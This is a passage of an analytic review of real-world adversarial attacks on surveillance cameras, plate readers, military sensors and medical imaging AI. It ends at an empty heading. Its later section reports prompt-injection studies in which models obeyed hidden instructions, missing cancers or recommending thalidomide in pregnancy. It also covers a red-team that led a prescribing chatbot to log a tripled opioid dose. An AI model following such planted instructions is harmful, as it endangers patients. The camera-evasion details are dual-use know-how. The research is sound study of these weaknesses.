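People trying to evade a surveillance camera have an advantage over someone trying to make a stranger's car miss a stop sign. They control what the camera photographs, such as their face, clothes or car, and can carry the same adversarial pattern past every camera. Many of these cameras are fixed to poles, so distances and angles vary less than they do for a moving car.

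People who object to surveillance cameras also have a lasting motive to defeat them. Flock Safety, an American company, sells roadside cameras that read number plates, and police use them to track vehicles. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who walks to a busy street a few times a week and holds a sign on a long pole in front of one of them. Such methods fit the argument that attackers have simpler means than adversarial attacks. But the sign works only while someone holds it there, and a driver who wants to cross a city unrecorded needs something that travels with the car.

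People trying to evade surveillance cameras have two disadvantages that attackers of road signs don't. They get no feedback, because they can't see whether the software logged them, whereas the researchers at Harman could read their test car's output after every lap. A pattern that fools the software also doesn't stop the camera from recording, so if the operator keeps the footage, a newer detector may find them months later.

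### Spectacles, patches and shirts

In the best-known early work, *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterns on spectacle frames that could stop a face-recognition model from identifying the wearer, or make it identify the wearer as somebody else. Tangermann (2019) reported in *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* that engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium had later hidden whole people from a detector, using a colourful printed patch that can be hung around the neck.

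A patch of this kind covers a small area and has to face the camera. The newer patches by Bagley and colleagues usually failed once the people carrying them moved. Patterned clothing works better during movement. When a pedestrian was filmed wearing the pattern by Wang and colleagues, the detector found the person in only 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night.

Whether that is good enough depends on how many frames the camera takes. If each frame independently has a chance d of detecting the wearer, the wearer escapes detection in all k frames with probability (1 − d)^k.

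| Frames taken | Never detected, by day | Never detected, at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 14.2% | 0.1% |

Video cameras commonly take 25 frames per second, so if a single detection were enough to log a person, even this pattern would rarely hide them for a whole walk past the camera. It would often work against a camera that takes a few still pictures. In practice, missed detections cluster, which helps the wearer, as does software that waits for several detections before it reports anyone. But the attackers designed the pattern for one particular detector, and a real camera may use a different one.

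### A surround for one number plate

Cameras that photograph passing cars may therefore be easier to evade than continuous video. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested a printed surround that leaves the plate uncovered. It attacks both stages of fast-alpr, an open-source program that uses a YOLO detector to find the plate and a second network to read the characters. The researchers made one version to prevent a correct reading and another to make the program output a specific number that differed from the real one by two characters.

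They photographed the car from 1.5 m to 15 m away and from up to 6 m to either side, in full sun, at dusk, at night under dim street lights and at night with a flash. They also photographed it from a drone in full sun. Across all the photos, the first version reduced the number of correct readings by 49.2%. The second reduced it by 39.8% and produced the chosen false number 13.8% of the time.

Lighting affected the results more than angle did. The first version worked best in full sun, where it cut correct readings by 60%. With a flash at night, correct readings rose by 35%. A number plate, unlike the printed surround, reflects light back towards its source, so the plate stood out brightly and was easy to read once the program had found it. The surround probably helped the program find the plate, because the researchers had designed the pattern to expand the detector's box around the whole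 surround.

This is a serious limitation, since plate readers may use their own infrared flash. Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test infrared cameras. They think a reflective surround could correct the failure but did not make one.

A reduction of about half also gives a driver limited protection if the camera takes several pictures. Suppose the program reads a clean plate correctly in 80% of pictures and a plate with the surround in about 41%. With the surround, at least one reading will be correct 79% of the time if the camera takes three independent pictures, and 93% of the time if it takes five. One correct reading among several wrong ones is less useful to the police than three that agree, but it still leaves a record. A driver who passes ten cameras on a journey also gives the system ten sets of pictures.

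The experiment is more worrying as evidence of how little money, labour and skill an attack requires. The whole attack cost less than $100, about half of it for printing, and used 300 photographs that one person labelled within several hours. Commercial AI assistants, ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote all the code and suggested both of the technical ideas that the researchers consider their main contributions. Such assistants reduce the skill an attacker needs, and stronger ones have since replaced both models.

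The law also weakens the argument that attackers have simpler methods. The obvious one here is to cover the plate, but that is illegal in Texas and a police officer can see it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue from Texas statute and case law that a surround fully outside the plate is legal there. If they are right, a driver who wants to avoid a fine has a reason to prefer an adversarial surround, unlike someone who wants to disable a stop sign.

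The test covered one car, one plate and one program, and the researchers had the program's weights. They did not try the surround on commercial systems, to avoid enabling harm. They expect simple defences, such as compressing a picture and sharpening it again, would remove many such perturbations.

### The patterned Toyota

The evidence on a commercial camera is thinner. In August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen and the YouTube car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a calculated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reported that the camera recorded the Yaris but apparently did not classify it as a car, and rightly called this "still a single test".

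One success in one attempt is little evidence of how often an attack works, because a pattern that works only 5% of the time could also succeed on its first try. Swearingen's other figures are also self-reported. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection programs he tried. Some of those programs are in systems associated with Flock, but a pattern that defeats an open-source component may not defeat the finished product.

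A fuller account in September was less favourable to the pattern. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* describes tests in which the camera identified the unaltered Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves no picture if its confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera stopped triggering only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view. It is unclear whether the car at Def Con also had covered windows.

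If the 75% threshold is correct, it makes the attacker's task easier. Researchers often use 50%, so a pattern that lowered confidence from 90% to 70% would fail in many published tests but succeed against this camera. Flock could lower the threshold in response, but the camera would then store more pictures that don't show a vehicle.

### What a hidden plate leaves in view

If an attack targets only the licence plate, the software can still recognise the rest of the car. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* quotes Flock's product page, which lists make, colour and body type among the details its cameras capture. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, cites a 2024 company presentation on a feature called Vehicle Fingerprint, which lets police search by stickers, roof racks and similar details when they don't have a full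 plate number.

A pattern over the whole car attacks this wider recognition as well, but makes the car easier for people to find. If one camera does save a picture, the pattern is the most distinctive thing in it, and any officer can describe it over the radio.

Some clothing is designed to make plate-reading software report plates that aren't there. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes a range by the designer Kate Rose, printed with imitation number plates. This kind of appearing attack may fill a database with junk, but it does not hide the wearer. DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against Flock's cameras, is also sceptical. Its *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026) calls such a shirt "not a proven countermeasure" and warns that it could give people a false sense of security, since many systems also check for a vehicle's shape, speed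 and position. The group's scepticism carries some weight because it would like the shirts to work.

False readings can still do harm. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that police detained a motoring journalist after a camera wrongly flagged the car he was driving as stolen, and that an audit in Los Angeles found that 32% of the cars flagged as stolen were false alarms. No attack was involved, but a surround that makes a plate reader output another driver's number, even one time in seven, could send the police after that driver.

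### Warnings about military systems

Military cameras search for things their owners badly want to hide. Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, listed the military among the areas most exposed to attacks on AI. It argued that these attacks exploit limits in the algorithms themselves, which developers can't fix as they would an ordinary bug. CSET's *Hacking AI* also warned that weaknesses in machine learning often can't be patched in the usual way.

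RAND, an American research organisation, was less alarmed. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, because they are hard to design and deploy and ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. The two positions are closer than they sound, and Andrew Lohn, who wrote *Hacking AI*, also co-wrote the RAND report.

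The RAND study describes a hypothetical case in which one side uses cameras, radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable enemy asset. People can examine only a small share of the data, so software searches all of it and people check what the software reports. This review catches false alarms but not hidden objects, because nobody looks at a picture in which the software found nothing.

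Zhang and colleagues first tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The classifier was 73% accurate without an attack.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
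| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy reduced the damage by only ten percentage points, which counts against the RAND report's claim that high knowledge requirements are a reason not to worry. Secrecy still makes an attack harder, because an attacker without the training data has to collect and label a substitute. But this experiment suggests that a military should not rely on keeping its model secret for protection. The outdoor results are stronger evidence for RAND's conclusion.

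### A Jeep in the desert

For the field test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a site in the high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m). They designed patches for three detectors with full access to each, and used EOT to make one patch tolerate changes in size. They attached some patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Printed patches were much less effective. From about 100 feet (30 m), they could make a detector locate the Jeep incorrectly, for instance by reporting two objects instead of one. Above roughly that height they stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. In a separate study published in 2022, Hartnett and colleagues reported overhead tests in a desert and concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples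 may be overstated.

The detectors were not well matched to the scene, which complicates the result. None had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building, but all three still located it in most frames without patches. Shrestha and colleagues' simulated roof decals likewise lost most of their effect with height.

Zhang and colleagues infer that an attacker facing a real surveillance aircraft might need patches at least the size of football fields. If the camera stays the same, a pattern one metre wide that stops working above 100 feet would have to be about 250 metres wide to look as large from 25,000 feet.

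But a real aircraft would probably carry a longer lens, and a focal length 250 times longer cancels out a distance 250 times greater. A detector that can find a vehicle from 25,000 feet must receive a reasonably detailed picture of it, and a patch on the roof would appear in the same detail. The searching side is protected if its detector needs less detail to find the vehicle than the patch needs to work. The field test shows that such a gap exists for these detectors and patches, but the football-field estimate doesn't follow from it.

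The report also argues that even a very good patch fails against video. If an attack works in 99% of frames, a camera taking 30 frames a second will still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which the researchers consider enough to track it. Whether it is enough depends on the tracker. If the tracker needs three detections in a row before it follows an object, and the frames are independent, the average wait is more than nine hours. A tracker that accepts isolated detections avoids this wait, but it will also follow more false alarms.

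### When the camera is lower

Roof patches have worked better against cameras mounted above a street. *ARMOR* describes tests in which researchers fixed printed patches to car roofs beneath a stationary overhead camera. They had designed the attack using a general car detector that the defender started from, without knowing how the defender would adapt it.

Adding a patch lowered the general detector's average confidence in the cars from 0.83 to 0.01. After the detector was trained on a few hundred pictures from the same camera, a patch lowered its confidence from 0.96 to 0.38, which is below the usual threshold of 0.50 for reporting a car. When the training also included random patches and blacked-out backgrounds, confidence fell only from 0.92 to 0.75, so the detector would still have reported most of the cars.

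Ordinary local training gave some protection, and the attack's effect on that model varied widely from car to car. Digital tests on drone footage of a car park gave a similar ranking of the detectors. The patch reduced the general detector's confidence from 0.78 to 0.04, but the locally trained detector still averaged 0.55 and the specially trained one 0.73.

These results are consistent with RAND's. A traffic camera has a clear view of the roof from a nearly constant position, which the attacker can find out. A drone's operator, not the vehicle's owner, chooses the height and angle. On present evidence, an attack on overhead imagery is therefore a more practical threat to a fixed traffic camera than to an aircraft searching open country.

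### Radar and recorded speech

Cameras are only one of the sensors in RAND's scenario. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from reflected radio pulses, so it works at night and can image objects through vegetation. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues added the bright reflection of a small metal reflector to each vehicle in a set of radar pictures. A detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect.

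Retraining the detector on pictures with reflectors brought its precision back to 56%. A reflector also draws attention to the place it is meant to hide, since bright spots in radar pictures usually come from metal or buildings. Transmitters that add false signals to the radar picture could fool people as well as software, so an attacker with one would gain nothing by calculating a perturbation that fools only the software.

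The researchers directly compared calculated and crude attacks on recorded speech. A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered Mandarin clips. Its accuracy fell to 70% with a calculated perturbation, 56% with added static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. Lowering the sampling rate by just 10% had a large effect, even though listeners couldn't hear the change.

The comparison is unfair to the calculated attack, which was designed to fool transcription, not speaker identification, so it supports the sceptics less strongly than it appears to. The calculated attack was also much harder to tell apart from untouched speech than the crude methods were. The report cites a newer attack made for speaker recognition that succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air, though in quiet rooms with the speaker next to the microphone.

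### Combining the sensors

A printed patch does not affect radar, so RAND recommends sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the evidence. Suppose a camera, a radar and a signals receiver each miss a real target 10% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens when an attack always hides the target from the camera, and when a decoy always fools the camera.

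| Rule for reporting a target | Real target missed, no attack | Real target missed, camera blinded | False target reported, no attack | False target reported, camera fooled by decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 0.1% | 1% | 14.3% | 100% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 19% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

A rule that accepts a detection from any one of the three sensors gives excellent protection against hiding and none against decoys. Requiring all three to agree does the reverse. A majority vote is a compromise, but an attack that blinds the camera still makes the system miss almost seven times as many targets as before.

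RAND's conclusion covers only attacks that hide real objects. The researchers left decoys for later work, although they note that many false reports could overwhelm the people who check them. This is a large gap, because tests on road signs suggest that making a system report something false can be easier than hiding something real. A side whose software accepts a report from any one sensor, so as not to miss anything, is also the most exposed to decoys.

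The sensors' errors are not fully independent either. As a warning, Zhang and colleagues cite the March 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car with a camera, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian crossing a road with a bicycle. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it never had enough history to predict the collision.

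The researchers therefore prefer a system that keeps a running record of every object and matches new detections to it, whatever label each sensor gives. Uber later made a similar change, and American accident investigators reported that the new software would have prevented the crash. A patch that only changed a vehicle's label would also be less useful against such a system. If a patch stopped the camera from reporting any object, however, the record would depend on the radar alone.

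### How quickly can the defender respond?

The Belfer and RAND reports differ most clearly over repair. RAND's researchers think updating a model against a particular attack is often trivial once someone has found it, as they did with the radar reflectors. Comiter was writing about the general weakness, which remains after each such repair. Both can be right, in which case the outcome depends on how quickly defenders repair their models and attackers find new attacks. Zhang and colleagues compare the contest to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio equipment.

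They estimate that developing a response takes days to weeks and that a software update can reach the equipment within hours. Detecting the attack is the uncertain step, and may depend on luck or on how often someone checks the data by hand. A hidden vehicle raises no alarm, so the searching side may learn about the patch only when another sensor or a person finds the vehicle. By then the patch may have served its purpose.

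## Does the argument apply to medical AI?

The Illinois group's argument about changing viewpoints has little force for medical AI. A radiographer takes the image with the patient in a set position and at a set exposure, and software then analyses the stored file. An attacker who alters the file after the scan doesn't need a pattern that survives changes in distance, angle or light. The argument that attackers have simpler means is stronger here. Someone who can alter a scan can often alter the written report too, and a clinician may notice that the software's answer doesn't match the image.

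### Standard pictures and stored files

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, quoted the Illinois group's remark about a curiosity and replied that medical images are highly standardised.

The attacker still has to reach the file. In a hospital, the scanner usually sends its images over an internal network to a central server, where radiologists retrieve them. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested this route with one hospital's permission. They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. When they scanned a dummy, they could intercept the images because the hospital's network carried them unencrypted. Within ten minutes they also had the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

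Patients' phone photographs of skin or wounds are the main exception. Distance, angle and light differ from one photograph to the next, so a pattern stuck beside a mole could fail for the same reasons as a pattern on a road sign. But this variation protects only against changes made in front of the camera. A patient can still alter the file before sending it, or take twenty photographs and send the one most likely to mislead the software.

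Finlayson and colleagues also suggest a physical attack that avoids the problem of viewpoint. An eye doctor could stick an adversarial patch on the camera's lens so that another company's software would classify every picture as diseased. The patch would move with the camera and always appear in the same place in the picture. But the researchers tested patches only by adding them to digital pictures, and a sticker on a real lens would probably be badly out of focus.

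### Attacks on three classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers, modelled on leading medical systems, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They attacked each with changes too small to see, using an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, and with a visible patch calculated by EOT.

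The black-box tests used an attack built on a separately trained model of the same design. The controls were ordinary patches made from the pictures that the classifier rated as the clearest examples of the wrong diagnosis. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
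| Invisible changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier had only two possible answers, so an accuracy of zero means the attacker could choose the diagnosis. The ordinary patches lowered accuracy far less, which shows that the adversarial patches worked because of their calculated patterns and not simply because they covered part of the picture.

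### Attackers without the model or its data

The black-box results may overstate what an outsider could do. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier medical studies of black-box attacks, including the one that produced these results, trained the target and substitute models on the same data. A real attacker may not have the hospital's or manufacturer's images.

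Bortsova and colleagues varied what the attacker knew. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope pictures of lymph nodes, and kept the changes to each picture subtle. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased picture a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a model that ranks every pair the wrong way round has an AUC of 0. These are the results for models trained from scratch:

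| The attacker's substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

An attacker who lacked both the design and the images therefore did much less damage. In practice, the damage could be even smaller, because the "different images" came from the same collection as the target's, while an outsider might have to use images from other hospitals and machines.

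The protection was much weaker for models that developers had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then adapted to medicine. Developers often do this, and all three of Finlayson's classifiers were built this way. When the target and the substitute were both first trained on ImageNet and then on the same medical images, the AUC on retinal pictures fell from 0.94 to 0.00 if the two models had the same design and to 0.24 if their designs differed.

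Keeping the medical images secret did not help much in that case. In another test, Bortsova and colleagues trained the target on about 3,900 retinal photographs and the substitute on about 39,000 others. With both models pre-trained on ImageNet, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13 when the models shared a design and to 0.45 when they did not. In the same test on chest X-rays, with a shared design, the attack cut the AUC only from 0.69 to 0.58.

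Bortsova and colleagues concluded that medical systems "may not be very easy to attack" in black-box settings, because the changes to the images became visible before they did the most damage. They based this conclusion on models trained from scratch, and it doesn't fit the pre-trained retinal models well. The researchers recommend that manufacturers avoid standard designs and public training data where this doesn't make the system much less accurate. They also recommend keeping details of the design unpublished.

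### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis?

Many people in health care have a financial interest in a diagnosis, whereas few people have a reason to make a stranger's car miss a stop sign. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. They describe three groups who might use adversarial examples.

- **Doctors and hospitals** often receive a fee for each procedure. One Florida dermatologist went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required software to confirm from a photograph that surgery was needed, a dishonest doctor could alter the photograph.
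- **Insurers** want to pay for fewer procedures. If the rules obliged an insurer to cover eye surgery whenever software diagnosed a disease, it could alter pictures of mild cases so that the software found nothing.
- **Companies running drug trials** need good results. If a regulator accepted software's measurements of tumours, a company could alter the scans to make its drug look effective.

These people would already have legitimate access to the images, so they wouldn't have to break into a hospital. They could also choose borderline cases, where even specialists disagree, so nobody could show that the software's answer was wrong.

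However, doctors and hospitals can already commit fraud without changing any image, by entering a billing code for a more expensive diagnosis or treatment, a practice called upcoding. An adversarial example becomes useful only if the insurer also uses software to check the image. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues called such checks "seemingly inevitable", but their examples were hypothetical.

Instead of making an adversarial example, a fraudster might simply send a picture of another patient who really has the disease. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs can be as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new picture with the patient's earlier ones, or search for the same person under another name. An adversarial example would pass both checks because it is still a picture of the right patient. This reply is sound, but it assumes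 that the insurer checks both the diagnosis and the patient's identity by computer and has no good defence against altered files.

The group developed its case and extended it to text in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science* in 2019. For example, a hypothetical program that assesses opioid risk might give a different answer if someone replaced a few words with carefully chosen synonyms.

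Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected to this picture of physicians as attackers. Slee argued that adversarial examples are surprisingly similar to the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that measures against them could do more harm than good. A doctor who rewords a note because software has wrongly refused a treatment does much the same thing as a fraudster, but for a legitimate reason.

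### Changing the scan or changing the report

The hospital server that stores the scans often stores the radiologists' reports too, so an attacker who controls it could change "tumour" to "no tumour" in a report without any machine learning. But the original scan would contradict the report if anyone looked at it again. Altering the scan before a radiologist reads it avoids this contradiction if the change fools the radiologist too.

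An invisible perturbation can't do that, so Mirsky and colleagues changed the visible contents of the scan. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their software cuts a small cube out of a lung scan, fills its centre with tissue that fits the surrounding anatomy, and pastes it back. One version adds cancerous growths and the other removes them.

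Three radiologists read 80 complete scans without knowing that 60 had been altered, 30 by adding cancer and 30 by removing it. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added cancer, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with cancer removed. All 30 of the added cancers and 26 of the 30 removals also fooled a prize-winning cancer-detection program.

Warning the radiologists about the attack helped only partly. In another 20 scans they read after the warning, 70% of the additions and 90% of the removals still succeeded, according to the paper's detailed results. The paper's introduction gives these figures as 60% and 87%.

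A cruder automatic method, which pasted ready-made tumours into healthy scans, was much less successful. A radiologist identified all ten of these scans as fakes, but also rejected three genuine ones. The simplest way to fake a scan is therefore not always good enough, but this is poor support for the importance of adversarial perturbations, because the successful attack put false evidence into the picture and would have worked just as well in a hospital with no AI.

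Hospitals can use a defence that isn't available for road signs. A scanner can attach a digital signature to each file, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. The standard format for medical images already allows this, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use it. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its customers didn't even encrypt their internal image traffic. A signature would reveal changes made to a file with a GAN or an invisible perturbation, but it wouldn't protect against a patch on the lens or an attacker who controlled the scanner.

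Hospitals may be slow to adopt such measures. Finlayson and colleagues point out that in 2013 most hospitals still used a 1978 system of disease codes, although a revision had come out in 1990. RAND estimates that a software update can reach military equipment within hours, but a hospital would probably take longer.

### What would a clinician notice?

Human review works best against attacks that add invisible noise to an image, the kind researchers have studied most. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, note that an expert may easily catch such an attack because the diagnosis no longer matches the image. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, warn that attacks may be imperceptible to radiologists. Both can be right, since a radiologist can check whether the image shows a tumour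 without noticing the noise.

Zhou and colleagues therefore studied a harder case, in which a GAN added cancerous tissue to mammograms or removed it. Their AI had correctly classified 363 of the original test images, but it classified 251 of the altered versions (69.1%) differently. Removing cancer changed the classification in 42 of 44 cases, and adding it did so in 209 of 319.

Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each mammogram in a mixed set was genuine or altered. They repeated the task with new images after studying 100 genuine mammograms, each shown beside its altered version.

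| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted, before | Real images accepted, before | Fakes spotted, after | Real images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Routinely checking mammograms for fakes would be impractical, even for the reader who spotted the most. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, this reader would catch 71 of the 100 fakes among 100,000 mammograms but also reject about 6,000 genuine images, or 84 for every fake caught. The reader with 12 years' experience almost never called a genuine image fake but missed about half the fakes even after training.

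The test may have made the fakes harder to spot than they would be in a clinic. The readers saw images at reduced resolution and had no patient history or earlier mammograms to compare them with. They also didn't make diagnoses, so the study didn't measure how many patients would have been misdiagnosed. Nor did it test whether doctors would overrule software they disagreed with, as human review requires.

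Human review can't stop an attack if no one looks at the image. In April 2018, the FDA announced that it had approved the first computer-vision program that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. An insurer's automatic check would also run without human review. Invisible perturbations are most useful to an attacker in these settings, and nearly useless where a radiologist reads every scan independently.

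### Instructions hidden in images and messages

Models that process language have made attacks on medical software easier, because an attacker can write an instruction, which is called prompt injection, instead of calculating a pattern. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, gave four general-purpose models pictures from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. They added an instruction to describe the organ but say it looked healthy. Some instructions were in the typed request and others in the picture, sometimes in tiny or faint letters.

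| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers found that the attack succeeded 33% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer didn't solve the problem. Telling the model to behave ethically helped only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the attack's success rate fell from 64.8% to 27.8% in that test. These models date from 2024, and even without an attack they missed so many cancers that no hospital should have relied on them for diagnosis. But the attack required no access to their internals and hardly any skill.

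Surgical video is a rare medical case in which the number of frames matters, as it does for a car. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put false text into 100 clips of operations and asked four models questions such as whether there was bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80% of the questions correctly without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 71% when the text appeared briefly at the start, 73% when it appeared briefly at the end, and 50% when it stayed on screen throughout. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 44% when the text appeared briefly at the start and to 24% when it stayed on screen.

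Good frames therefore help a model recover, much as the Illinois group expected. But someone who has broken into the link between the camera and the model can put the text in every frame with no extra effort. A surgeon looking at the same screen might notice the text, though less conspicuous text, made to resemble the device's own display, still misled the models in some cases.

Patients who use a chatbot at home may have no clinician to check its advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 108 conversations in which hidden instructions promoted an unsuitable treatment. Three small commercial models recommended it in 94.4% of them, compared with 3.7% of conversations without an attack.

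In a follow-up, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which is strictly contraindicated in pregnancy, to a pregnant patient in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. Five attempts per model is a very small sample, since an attack that works 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time.

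The sceptics have a good answer to the browser attack, which is that someone who can change the patient's message before it reaches the model can usually also replace the reply on the screen with any advice they like. Instructions hidden in a document or picture are a more serious problem, because they can reach the model without the attacker controlling anyone's computer.

In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend several layers of protection for hospitals and consider human approval of important actions the most critical. For example, a program might draft a change to a patient's medication, but a clinician would have to approve it before it took effect. This protects the patient only if the clinician checks the patient's records, not just the program's summary.

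### Attacks on medical AI in use

When the *Science* article appeared, the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre with which two of the article's authors were affiliated, wrote that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact "in the wild". AuntMinnie's *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?* also reported that nobody had found cutting-edge attacks in health care, although upcoding was rampant.

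There appears to be no publicly confirmed malicious attack on a clinical AI system in use, though regulators' files and incident databases may contain cases that never reached the press. The closest known case is a security test of a medical chatbot run by Doctronic, an American company taking part in a Utah pilot scheme that lets AI renew prescriptions. In January 2026, researchers at the security firm Mindgard gave the chatbot a fabricated regulatory bulletin, and it then said it would triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026).

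Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) describes the techniques as relatively simple and reports that the researchers said the flaws persisted after they alerted the company. The researchers used prompt injection through ordinary conversation, with no calculated perturbation.

Doctronic and Utah officials replied that the researchers had tested the company's public chatbot. The company also told MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text doesn't authorise a prescription, and that the Utah pilot bars the AI from renewing controlled drugs or changing a patient's treatment. If so, the attack succeeded against the model, but the rest of the system would have stopped it. However, Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that the chatbot wrote the tripled dose into clinical notes, which went to a real doctor. The main safeguard would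 then have been the doctor's own check of the patient's earlier prescriptions.

The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence against fraud in particular. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may eventually find out, but a successful false insurance claim looks like a genuine one, and the doctor, the patient and the insurer may all have no reason to examine the image again.

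## Does the argument apply to digital systems such as malware filters and chatbots?

The Illinois group's argument doesn't directly apply to malware filters, spam filters or chatbots, because the attacker's input doesn't pass through a camera. The attacker sends a file or a message, and the model receives it exactly as the attacker wrote it. Distance can't blur it, and there are no later frames to correct a mistake.

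Attacks on digital systems don't have to work through a camera, but they face other constraints. Malicious software (malware) that gets past a filter is useless if the changes have broken it. Fraudulent emails, like the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, have to persuade their readers as well as pass the filter. The model's owner may also retrain it or run a different filter behind it, so an attack that works today may fail next week. But a digital attacker can check some of this in advance, by running the altered malware on a spare computer or rereading the email, while someone with a printed stop sign can't test every way a car might approach it.

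### From a list of features to a working file

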